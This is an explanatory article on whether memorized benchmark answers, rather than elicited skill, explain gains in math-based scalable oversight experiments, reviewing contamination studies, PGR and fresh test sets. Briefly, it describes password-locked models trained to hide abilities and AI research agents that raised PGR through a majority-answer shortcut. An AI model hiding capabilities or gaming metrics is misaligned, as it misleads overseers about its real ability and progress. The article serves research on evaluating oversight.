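# Memorized benchmark answers in math-based oversight experiments

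## How can a memorized answer be mistaken for a skill that oversight drew out?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Nobody can yet run the most important experiment, in which people train a system that outperforms them in all areas, so researchers run smaller versions, often with a weak language model in place of the human. Many use math problems because researchers can afterwards check the strong model's answers against known ones. But most of these problems and their answers are on the public internet, and language models learn from text collected there, so a model that gives the right answer may have memorized it rather than worked it out.

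This matters for an experiment by Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*. The strong model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model with 7 billion parameters, and the supervisor was a related model about a fifth of its size. The supervisor wrote one solution to each of a set of competition problems, and the researchers trained the strong model to imitate all of the solutions, right and wrong. On MATH-500, a standard test of 500 competition problems, the supervisor scored 59.0%, while the strong model scored 60.2% before training and 71.2% after. When the researchers trained the strong model only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, it still reached 70.2%.

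The supervisor labeled training problems, not test problems, so much of the gain probably came from something the strong model already had. Yuan and colleagues take that something to be reasoning ability. On their reading, even a wrong solution can have the shape of a careful step-by-step argument, and imitating that shape unlocks a latent skill: an ability to solve new problems that a model has but does not show by default. The rival explanation is that the strong model's original training data contained many of the test problems along with their answers, and that the imitation training made it more likely to give those answers back. (Some of the gain may also be plain teaching, since a solution with a wrong ending can contain a lot of correct steps.)

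One problem from the paper's case study shows how hard it can be to tell skill from memorization. The problem considers sequences of at most ten sets, each set drawn from the numbers 1 to 10 and each contained in the next, and asks for the last digit of the number of such sequences. There are $(n+1)^{10}$ sequences of length $n$, so the answer is the last digit of $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$, which is 5. The supervisor found this sum but took $5^{10}$ to end in 0, and so answered 0. Before training, the strong model set up the count wrongly, wrote a line of Python and supplied the output itself. After training, it wrote a long solution in the supervisor's style and got the answer right. It may have done the arithmetic correctly, or its training data may have contained a solution to this problem, and writing in the style of a solution may have triggered the memorized answer.

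The score doesn't show whether a model memorized the answers or used a skill that oversight drew out, because it counts only final answers that match the key. A larger gain doesn't settle this either, since memorizing many answers can also produce a large gain. Even the result from training on only wrong solutions is weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because wrong labels on the training problems don't erase memorized answers to the test problems.

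Whether a method draws out skill or memorized answers matters a great deal for oversight, even if it matters little to someone who just wants a high score on MATH-500. Oversight methods are meant for problems that nobody can yet solve or check. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, give the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list of mathematics problems, as an example. No training data contains the answers to the ones that remain open, so a method that only draws out memorized answers would not help with them, though one that draws out skill might.

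### Why researchers use math, and which problems they use

An oversight experiment needs an unreliable judge, whose labels the strong model trains on, and a reliable one, whose labels the researcher uses to measure the result. In math, the reliable judge can be a short program that compares a final number with the answer key, so grading doesn't require subjective judgment, as it would for an essay. Math answers are also hard to guess. A coin flip scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task, but a blind guess at an integer from 0 to 999 has a one in a thousand chance of being right. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, give the low chance of guessing correctly as one way reasoning tasks differ from classification. Luck therefore can't explain a high score, but the model may still have memorized the answers.

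GSM8K is the easiest of the usual test sets. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and it contains 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, all grade-school word problems. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reprints a typical one: in 3 years Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age, Ernesto is 11, how old is Jayden now? The dataset's answer field contains the full working (11 + 3 = 14, 14 / 2 = 7, 7 − 3 = 4) followed by the final answer, 4.

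*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each problem has a full written solution and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are level 5.

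MATH-500 is a subset of the MATH test problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare giving a model feedback on only its final answer with giving it feedback on every step. Later researchers adopted the same 500 problems, partly because a small test takes less compute to run. As a result, much of the rest of the MATH test set, which the dataset's creators meant for testing, is now ordinary training material. Sun and colleagues, for instance, keep the 500 for testing, set aside another 500 for validation, and add the remaining 4,000 test problems to their training set.

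Researchers also test directly on recent contests. Yuan and colleagues use 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12, part of the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), which are the broad entry-level rounds. The AIME is the harder follow-up, with two 15-problem exams a year. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes the public AIME 2024 dataset as 30 problems with official answers, all integers from 0 to 999, and detailed solutions.

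All of these sets are public and include answers. Contest problems can also enter the training data through Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition math that hosts past problems with solutions contributed by its users. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) gathered 6,469 problems and 14,223 solutions from it. Since MATH draws on the same contests, a developer could delete every copy of the MATH files from the training data and still leave many of its problems in, worded a little differently and with two or three solutions each. Using problems from a new contest avoids this only for a while. Students sat the 2025 AIME on February 6 and 12, according to *USA* (2026), so its problems were new to a model whose training data ends in 2024 but may not be new to a model from 2026.

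### The weak-to-strong experiment

The standard design comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Have it label a fresh batch of examples, and record its score on the test set.
2. Train a large model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels, mistakes included. Its test score is the weak-to-strong score.
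3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its test score is the strong ceiling, which stands for what the large model can do when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

If the strong student merely copied its supervisor it would end up with the supervisor's score. Burns and colleagues found that it usually does better (on language tasks GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap), though they warned that pretraining on human-level work may make such skills artificially easy to draw out. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

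$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong score} - \text{weak score}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as if all its labels had been correct. In the Qwen experiment, the weak score was 59.0, the weak-to-strong score was 71.2 and the ceiling was 80.2, so the PGR was (71.2 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 12.2 / 21.2, or about 0.58. Yuan and colleagues calculate their "reasoning gap recovered" the same way, except that their ceiling is the same student's score after reinforcement learning rather than after imitating correct solutions.

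PGR can mislead even without memorization, because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score rather than the student's own starting score. Yuan and colleagues also tried a much weaker supervisor, which scored 32.2%. Training on its unfiltered solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, yet the PGR was still 41%.

When the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small, a small change in score also causes a large change in PGR. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports improving a Llama 3 model's GSM8K score from 75.20% to 81.50%, which raised its PGR from 7% to 120%. Those figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points. (PGR can exceed 100% because the ceiling is the result of one training run, and a different recipe can beat it.) Gaps on these tests are likely to keep shrinking. *Rethinking Generalization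 in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports 93.7% on MATH-500 for an open model with 8 billion parameters, compared with a best result of 78% from Lightman and colleagues in 2023.

The training in step 2 can matter less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues used Gemma-2b, which scored 25.17% on GSM8K, to supervise the far larger Llama2-70b. The first stage of training brought the large model to as much as 60.12%, and a second stage, in which it learned to prefer probably correct solutions to probably wrong ones, brought it to 64.52%. But the large model scored 56.48% without this training when its prompt included four of the supervisor's solutions. It could therefore reach most of its final score from the start, and the supervisor mainly showed it what an answer should look like. This is elicitation, meaning any prompting or training that gets a model to show what it can already do. Elicitation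 does not always work; on MATH, plain training on Gemma-2b's solutions left the large model at 10.0%, below the supervisor's own 11.6%.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use this design in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where AI agents search for methods that raise PGR and one of the test tasks is checking math answers. They report taking care that nobody could solve their datasets just by memorizing pretraining data. But the agents found a different shortcut on the math task. The most frequent answer to a problem in the dataset was often the correct one, so a method could score well without using the supervisor or any latent skill. PGR does not distinguish this shortcut, or memorization, from a skill that oversight drew out.

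### The easy-to-hard experiment

Sun and colleagues assume instead that people in the future will be able to supervise easy tasks reliably and hard tasks not at all. MATH suits this setup because its problems are labeled by difficulty. The researchers treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and use them with their solutions, while for levels 4 and 5, which count as hard, the model gets only the questions. They can train a model on the easy solutions and test it on the hard problems. They can also train a second model on the easy problems to score solutions, then use its scores to select or reinforce good solutions to the hard ones. Here too, the hope is that supervision on one kind of problem draws out ability on another, but the researchers can withhold the hard solutions only from their own training set. The published solutions to level 5 problems may well have been in the pretraining data. *Limits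 of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) finds that a small model scores 39.4% on MATH problems with numerical answers after training on levels 1 to 3, and 39.0% after training on all five levels. This result fits real transfer from easy to hard problems, but it would also fit a model that had memorized answers to the hard problems during pretraining.

### Exposure, recall and skill

Exposure means that a test problem, its answer or its solution was in the training data. Recall means that the model produces an answer because training stored it, with or without a plausible derivation. Skill is the ability to solve new problems of the same kind. A model that was exposed to a problem may not recall the answer, and a model that does recall it may still have the skill to solve similar problems.

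A model may be unable to recall a problem that was in its training data, since one page among billions may leave no usable trace. It can also recall an answer and have the skill to work it out, just as most adults know by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 but could also calculate it. A reader who credits that model with the skill is right, even though its correct answer came from recall. Recall without skill is the damaging case because the score is then an unreliable guide to performance on new problems, and this is why exposure counts as contamination.

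Finding a problem in the training data does not prove that the model lacks the skill to solve it, but confirming that the problem was absent in every form rules out recall. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by deliberately hiding a skill they know the model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then tests whether other methods can restore it. The math experiments did not hide a known skill in this way, so the score is the main evidence that a latent skill existed at all.

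It also matters what exactly the model was exposed to. Take the problem about Jayden's age:

- With the question alone, a model might be able to complete the wording from its first few words, but it has no answer to recall.
- With the question and the final answer, it can produce "4" and may write some invented working in front of it.
- With the full solution, it can reproduce the working too. Grading each step instead of the final answer would not catch this, because the steps are correct.
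- With a reworded version, in which Jayden and Ernesto have other names and the numbers stay the same, "4" is still the right answer, and a search of the training data for the original text would find nothing.

If the reworded version also changes the numbers, the stored "4" no longer helps and only the method does. Relying on a familiar method doesn't obviously count against the model. Schools mostly judge whether students can do such problems by whether they can apply a familiar method to new numbers, and a model could hardly have learned to do them without seeing similar ones. For grade-school arithmetic, the difference between recall and skill is therefore partly a matter of degree. The difference is clearer for an AIME problem that depends on one unusual trick, because a model may have memorized the trick with that problem and be unable to find it for any other.

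## Were the test problems in the training data, and how much does exposure raise scores?

Developers rarely publish their training data, so for most strong models outsiders can't check whether a given test problem was in it. The public evidence comes from a few disclosures by developers and from searches of openly available training data. It shows that some exposure happens, but not how much it raises scores. To measure that, researchers have deliberately trained models on test problems and compared them with models that hadn't seen those problems.

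### What disclosures and searches have found

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains one of the few direct disclosures. To improve GPT-4's mathematical reasoning, the company added some of the problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the pretraining data, where they made up a tiny fraction of the total. GPT-4, the strong student in some of Burns and colleagues' experiments, had therefore been trained on problems of the same kind as the test problems, though this mixing did not expose it to the test problems themselves. OpenAI recommends treating GPT-4's GSM8K score of 92.0% as somewhere between few-shot performance on an unfamiliar task and performance after training specifically for the benchmark.

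The company also checked whether GSM8K's test problems were in the pretraining data. It removed the spaces and symbols from each problem, picked three 50-character strings at random, and searched the data for them. In a sample of 1,000 problems, about 1% had a match. If GPT-4 had recalled the answers to all of those, its score would have risen by at most about one percentage point. The report gives no such figure for the MATH test set.

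A match in this check is weak evidence of recall, because the search covered questions and ignored answers. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, the same method flagged 39% of the multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 got 64% of the flagged questions right and 84% of the others. Across all the exams it tried, OpenAI found that removing flagged questions raised the score about as often as it lowered it. (The flagged questions may also have been harder, so the comparison doesn't show that exposure had no effect.)

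In *MATHPILE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for MATH problems in an open corpus they were building, which had about 9.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical text. They wanted to remove benchmark problems, so they split every document into lines and looked for lines identical to a line in a benchmark's questions or answers. They found 23 questions from the MATH test set, none with its answer, and no GSM8K problems. Some of the 23 came from textbooks on the AMC competitions.

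Wang and colleagues then ran the search on OpenWebMath, a collection of 14.7 billion tokens from math web pages, and counted 195 occurrences of MATH test questions. Many were repeats, so fewer than 195 different problems appeared, which is less than 4% of the 5,000 in the test set. However, they describe their counts as minimums, because a single changed character in a line is enough to hide a copy.

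Recall could explain only a small part of a gain like the 11 points in the Qwen experiment if exact copies were the only form of exposure and other corpora contained them at similar rates. We can't rely on either assumption, because Qwen's training data is not public and exact copies are the easiest kind of exposure to find and remove.

### Why text filters miss reworded problems

Most filters for test problems look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A simple filter fixes n at, say, 8 and deletes any training document that shares an n-gram with the test set. If n is small, the filter deletes a lot of unrelated text, because phrases like "how old is" are common, but if n is large, it can miss copies with a few words changed.

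In the problem about Jayden, Jayden will be half of Ernesto's age in 3 years, Ernesto is 11, and the question is how old Jayden is now. A worksheet might word it differently: "Tom is 11. Three years from now his sister Ava will be half as old as he is. What is Ava's age today?" The answer is still 4, but the longest run of words the two versions share is "will be half". To catch the worksheet, the filter would have to match three-word runs, and it would then delete nearly everything else too. The 50-character check on GPT-4's data would miss even a version that changed only Ernesto's name, because every 50-character stretch of the problem includes that name.

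Soft contamination occurs when the training data contains a version of a test item that has the same meaning but shares little of its text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for it in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They computed embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, so texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They did this for each test item, 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages. For each item, they picked the closest training texts and had another language model judge whether any was equivalent to it.

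They found an equivalent text for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner's programming tasks, and for 77.5% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. The CodeForces figure fell to 28.4% when they checked only the closest text to each problem instead of the closest 100. The judge's standard was also fairly loose, since a text could count as equivalent if it covered only part of the problem, or the problem and more. Exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, were in the data that Olmo 3's developers used for reinforcement learning, despite their efforts to keep test items out.

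The study includes no math benchmarks, so it gives no rate for GSM8K or MATH. Its MBPP result does suggest what to expect for easy math problems. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, an exercise people will often write without having seen MBPP. The same is probably true of a puzzle about two people's ages, but it is less likely for a hard AIME problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how such texts affect scores. They used MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that its creators generated from logical structures. The search had found no equivalents of these mysteries in Olmo 3's data. The researchers wrote new stories with the same or nearly the same structures and trained the model on those that matched half of the benchmark. Its score on that half rose from 66.0% to between 85% and 88%. Its score on the other half rose just as much, although the model had not seen those stories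 in any form. Its score on a different set of detective puzzles hardly changed.

This result is hard to classify as either recall or skill. The model can't have recalled answers to the unseen half, yet what it learned was too narrow to help with similar puzzles from another source. A math experiment that trains and tests on the same benchmark could produce a similar gain even if the model had memorized none of the test answers.

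A smaller amount of reworded test data also raised scores. In a separate run, the researchers replaced only 5% of 10,000 ordinary training examples with reworded MuSR items. The resulting model scored 66.4% on the half it had seen in reworded form, while a model trained on the clean examples scored 50.0% on the whole benchmark. This time, the score on the unseen half rose much less, to 54.4%.

### What repeated copies do to a small model

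Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, tested the effect of training on exact copies of MATH under tighter control. They trained small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on educational web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, solutions included. The copies replaced web text, so all models of a given size were trained on the same total amount of text.

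With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as clean ones, which could solve almost nothing. At around 100 copies the score jumped to its ceiling. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens and the largest model read about 6.9 billion, so ten copies were 0.2% of its training text and a hundred were 2%. (While doing this work the researchers found that a widely used grading program had been marking about 30% of MATH's own reference solutions as wrong. Some published MATH scores from before August 2025 may therefore be too low.)

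They then made two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, and one with the same wording but new numbers and answers. None of the reported scores on either version exceeded 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000, at any dose up to 316 copies. The failure on reworded problems is more informative than the unsurprising failure on problems with new answers, because the stored answers were still right. These models could evidently retrieve an answer only when the prompt matched the text they had stored.

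Seeing the test set once measurably changed the models, even though they still could not recall the answers and their scores stayed near the baseline. The researchers detected the change by measuring each model's loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the more probable the model finds each correct next token. From the clean models they estimated a floor of 3.594, the loss that a model would approach with unlimited computing power and no exposure to the test set. At that loss, a model gives the correct token a probability of about 3% on average. Almost all the models that had seen even one copy were already below this floor. With 316 copies, the estimated floor fell to 0.0347, or about 97% per token. The floors are extrapolations from a handful of small models, so their exact values deserve little weight.

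The gap between a lower loss and a correct answer has to do with length. A multiple-choice test needs one letter, whereas a model that recalls a MATH solution has to reproduce a long string of tokens without losing its way. If it gets each token right with a probability of 99%, it will finish a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. In fact the probability changes along the way, because the further the model gets into a stored solution, the more clearly the text so far identifies it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on the $t$-th token usually follows

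$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is uncertainty that never goes away and the second term is uncertainty that fades as the solution proceeds. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reproducing a whole solution of $T$ tokens:

$$P(T) \approx \exp\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha} - 1\right)\right)$$

If $E$ is well above zero, as it is when the model has seen few copies, this probability shrinks exponentially with solution length, so the model is very unlikely to recite a long solution. If $E$ is close to zero but $\alpha$ is below 1, the probability falls more slowly but still tends to zero, because the uncertainty fades too slowly. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the uncertainty fades fast enough for the probability to level off, and the model can recite a solution of any length.

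Scores also depend on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often, and any of these can make it depart from a memorized solution. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the score by a factor of 40 with 1,000 copies, down to the level of a clean model, but only by a factor of about 2 with ten copies or fewer. Accuracy fell most on long solutions. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same increase in temperature eliminated about 45% of the accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it at 400 tokens.

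Schaeffer and colleagues compare high-temperature sampling to a truth serum that separates contaminated scores from real ability. That may be too optimistic for stronger models. Their models had no mathematical skill, so they had to reproduce the memorized solution from beginning to end. A more capable model could write its own working, make a mistake, and still give a memorized final answer of one or two tokens. Long solutions and high temperatures would interfere much less with recalling such a short answer.

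In general, the numbers from this experiment should not be applied to large models. The researchers warn that their thresholds may shift with scale, and they trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, so they can't tell how much the results vary by chance. It is also unclear whether the number of copies or their share of the training text matters more. A hundred copies were 2% of the text here, but would be about 0.001% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The finding that a model with almost no mathematical ability can get a near-perfect score on MATH does carry over. But the total collapse on altered problems was possible only because the model had no underlying skill. A large model that has both seen the test and learned some math should lose only part of its score on altered problems. Experiments with newly written problems, such as GSM1k, address the size of that loss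 more directly.

### How later training brings stored answers back

An oversight experiment usually takes a pretrained model and trains it further, often on problems that are not in the test set. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied how further training on clean problems affects answers a model has already memorized. They used four open models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3.

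They continued pretraining each model on 25 billion tokens of web text, code and math, once with five copies of the GSM8K test set scattered through the first 2 billion tokens and once without them. They then trained both versions of each model on GSM8K's training problems, using one of two methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. The second was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO the model writes several attempts at each problem (16 in this study), a program gives them points for a correct answer and the right format, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

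The contaminated model's GSM8K score spiked right after the exposure. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, its lead over the clean model was close to zero, and anyone who tested only then would have concluded that the exposure did no harm. The lead returned after SFT or GRPO. It was above 2 points in every case except the smallest Qwen model after SFT, and it reached 4 points for that same model after GRPO. Neither SFT nor GRPO included any test problems, so the extra points must have come from something the models had retained from the earlier exposure.

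To find out whether the contaminated models had simply become better at math, Kocyigit and Yildirim compared the pairs on GSMPlus, a benchmark of GSM8K problems edited to be trickier. After SFT, the contaminated models had no additional lead on GSMPlus, so their extra points on GSM8K did not reflect better math ability. After GRPO, they did lead on GSMPlus, though by less than on GSM8K. In larger models, SFT widened the gap between the leads on the two benchmarks, while GRPO narrowed it and sometimes reversed it. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can turn leaked test problems into a more general improvement.

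GSMPlus is a doubtful choice for a clean benchmark because the contaminated models may have seen the original versions of its problems. Where an edit left the answer unchanged, a memorized answer would still have helped. Some of GRPO's apparent generalization could therefore be soft contamination. This objection applies less to the coding half of the study, where MBPP was the leaked benchmark and HumanEval, a separately written set of programming tasks, was the clean one. The pattern there was similar.

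The gaps are also small for a test of this size. By the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use for their error bars, two models that each score around 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems would have to differ by about 3.7 points before the 95% interval excluded zero. The formula is probably too cautious when both models answer the same questions, because it treats their scores as independent, but it also leaves out variation between training runs. A single gap of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence, but nearly all of the gaps are in the same direction, which is stronger evidence. The starting models may also have already seen GSM8K, and partial-prompt tests on Qwen models bear on that question. If they had, the true effect of exposure would be larger than the measured one.

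Schaeffer and colleagues got a different result when they fine-tuned their own models on MATH's training set. SFT lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, made no difference at ten, and raised it above that. The heavily contaminated models were losing their stored solutions, but in 14 of 17 conditions fine-tuning improved their loss on renumbered problems, so they were learning something general while they forgot. The two studies differ in model size, dose, the models' prior math knowledge, and whether they measured loss or score, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Whether SFT revives stored answers or overwrites them probably depends on the case, and Kocyigit and Yildirim's models more closely resemble those in oversight experiments.

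Their result somewhat supports the rival explanation of the Qwen experiment, because it shows that training on other problems can bring out memorized test answers. But 2 to 4 points is much less than 11, and nobody knows how often the MATH-500 problems appeared in Qwen's training data.

### What turns exposure into recall

Repetition has the clearest effect. In the experiment with MATH copies, recall rose from almost none at 10 copies to almost complete at 100. The same number of copies also lowered loss proportionally more in larger models. Earlier studies that Schaeffer and colleagues review found that larger models memorize more text, do so faster and forget less of it during training. A frontier model might therefore need far fewer than 100 copies to reach the same recall.

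Further pretraining on fresh text weakens recall. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained their models on up to 16 times as much text without adding copies of the test problems, the clean models got better at MATH, while the heavily contaminated ones got worse because the copies made up a smaller share of their training data. The decline began at 32 copies in the 34-million-parameter models and at a single copy in the 93-million-parameter models. Larger models seem to gain more from exposure but also to lose that advantage more readily when a lot of new text follows. The timing of exposure probably matters for the same reason, since less new text follows a leak that occurs near the end of training or in the fine-tuning data. The ZebraLogic copies were in the data for a late stage. However, the GSM8K leads that vanished and then returned suggest that a model may retain the effects of exposure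 even when its scores no longer show them.

It also matters whether the training data included the answers. In an earlier experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues summarize, researchers pretrained some models on the test questions alone and others on the questions with their answers, and scores rose significantly for those trained with the answers. This makes the corpus counts hard to combine with the controlled studies. OpenAI searched only for questions, and the 23 that Wang and colleagues found in their own corpus had no answers beside them, whereas every copy in the MATH experiment included its full solution. Solutions are also harder to search for, because people write up the same problem in different ways, so a count of questions is little guide to how many solutions were in a model's training data.

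## What happens to scores on problems the models cannot have seen?

Even when a model's training data is secret, researchers can test the model on a fresh set, meaning problems that people wrote or first published after the developer collected the data. The model has no stored answers to these problems, so if they are as hard as the old ones, the drop in score shows how much exposure to the old problems had raised the original score. Most disagreement over fresh-set studies is about whether the new problems are equally hard.

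### GSM1k, a hand-written double of GSM8K

The best-known fresh set for grade-school math is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built to resemble GSM8K as closely as possible. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number of steps, without help from any language model. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded those where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 survived this check and 1,375 survived a final audit. The researchers then dropped more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models do worse with large numbers. That left 1,205 problems. In one of them, Lee buys 6 shares at \$40 each and wants to know what price per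 share would earn him \$24. (He needs \$4 more per share, so \$44.)

To check how well the new problems matched GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues showed annotators four GSM8K problems and one new problem and paid them for spotting the new one. The annotators succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In a second check, 14 people given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set is about as hard for people as the old one, and possibly a little easier. The researchers also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K, and both did about equally well on the two sets. This check is probably weak, since models that old solve few problems of either kind.

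The researchers then tested the leading models of mid-2024. The worst ones scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With sets of this size, an 8-point drop is hard to explain by chance, while a 2-point drop in a single model means little. Nearly every model in the Phi (Microsoft) and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems. The frontier GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

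Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k, about as many as Llama2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. Unlike the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of MATH, Phi-2 had some skill, though its benchmark score overstated it.

A drop doesn't prove that a model memorized test answers. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists three other explanations: the matching may be imperfect, the new problems may be harder in some respect that nobody measured, or the model may have adapted to the habits of GSM8K's writers without storing any particular problem. The paper proposes testing the match by checking whether a simple classifier can tell the two sets apart from their surface features. Zhang and colleagues checked for memorization by measuring the probability each model assigns to the text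 of the GSM8K test set, assuming that a model gives higher probability to text it has seen. Models that assigned the text higher probability tended to have larger drops.

The paper is inconsistent about the strength of this relationship. The abstract gives a Spearman $r^2$ of 0.36, while the analysis section gives 0.36 as the rank correlation itself, which would make $r^2$ about 0.13. The lower figure looks more likely because the paper also reports a p-value of 0.03. An $r^2$ of 0.36 would mean a correlation of 0.6, which would give a much smaller p-value across dozens of models. Either way, most of the variation between models has some other source.

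The Llemma models are one exception. They assigned GSM8K's text a very high probability, and their developers had found a few of its problems in the training data, yet their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL is another exception, with one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a process reward model (PRM), a model that scores each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the PRM passed on information about correct solutions to GSM8K problems, even if the problems were never in the training data. If so, a supervisor can expose the strong model to information about benchmark solutions, and searching the strong model's pretraining data would not reveal it.

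GSM1k is now more useful as a historical reference than as a current test. To keep the problems out of training data, Zhang and colleagues withheld them but promised to publish them by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. That deadline has passed, and later researchers do use the set. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so drops of the size seen in 2024 still occur. The paper says there is "zero possibility" that GSM1k is in existing training data, which was a reasonable claim for models from 2024 but is too strong for models trained since the promised release date. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, more cautiously treats the 2024 result as evidence of exposure under that study's assumptions, without assuming that the problems were new to every model.

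### Contests as a yearly supply of fresh problems

Writing a thousand matched problems is expensive, and the set can serve as unseen problems only once. Math contests produce new problems every year, and organizers already check them for originality. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) runs models on each contest within hours or days of its release. Lightman and colleagues used recent exam questions in a similar way.

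A contest is fresh only for models trained before it came out. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) uses AIME 2026 as a clean test for all seven of its models, but notes that AIME 2025 is fresh only for the Qwen2.5 models and the models that DeepSeek fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math. The student in the Qwen experiment is from the same generation, so AIME 2025 would have been fresh for it too, unlike the 2023 AMC problems that Yuan and colleagues used.

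A model may have seen problems published after its announced knowledge cutoff, so only a contest held after the model's release is clearly safe to test on. Developers often build several releases on one pretrained model and can add newer material in later training. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which has a cutoff of January 2025 but came out in February 2026. Its training data could therefore have included a physics exam from July 2025.

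*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared AIME problems with its training and validation data, most of which came from DAPO, a collection of problems for reinforcement learning. It had to remove 54 of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, but none of the 60 from 2024 and 2025.

A model's scores on two years of the same contest may differ because one year's exam was harder. Balunovic and colleagues correct for this with human results. Suppose a student who beat 90% of the field got 9 problems right in 2024 and 8 in 2025. A model that got 8 right in 2025 should have got about 9 right in 2024, and a much higher 2024 score suggests that it had already seen the problems. On the AIME, many models scored higher on the 2024 problems than this method predicts, often by 10% to 20%. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, beat the prediction by about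 40%. The differences were much smaller on the HMMT, a less famous contest run by students at Harvard and MIT.

QwQ-32B-Preview comes from the same developer as the student in the Qwen experiment. In *Data for Mathematical Copilots*, Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that nobody had reported a contamination test for QwQ-32B-Preview's score of over 90% on MATH.

Human results are an imperfect measure of how hard a problem is for a model, since a problem that is easy for students can be hard for a model and vice versa. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and every model faces the same 30. If the 2024 problems happened to suit language models, all the models would score above the prediction, so their agreement is weaker evidence of exposure than it seems. But that would not explain why QwQ-32B-Preview stands out from other models on the same problems. The smaller differences on the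 HMMT are also evidence against a general mismatch between what people and models find hard. Exposure to AIME 2024 is the most likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

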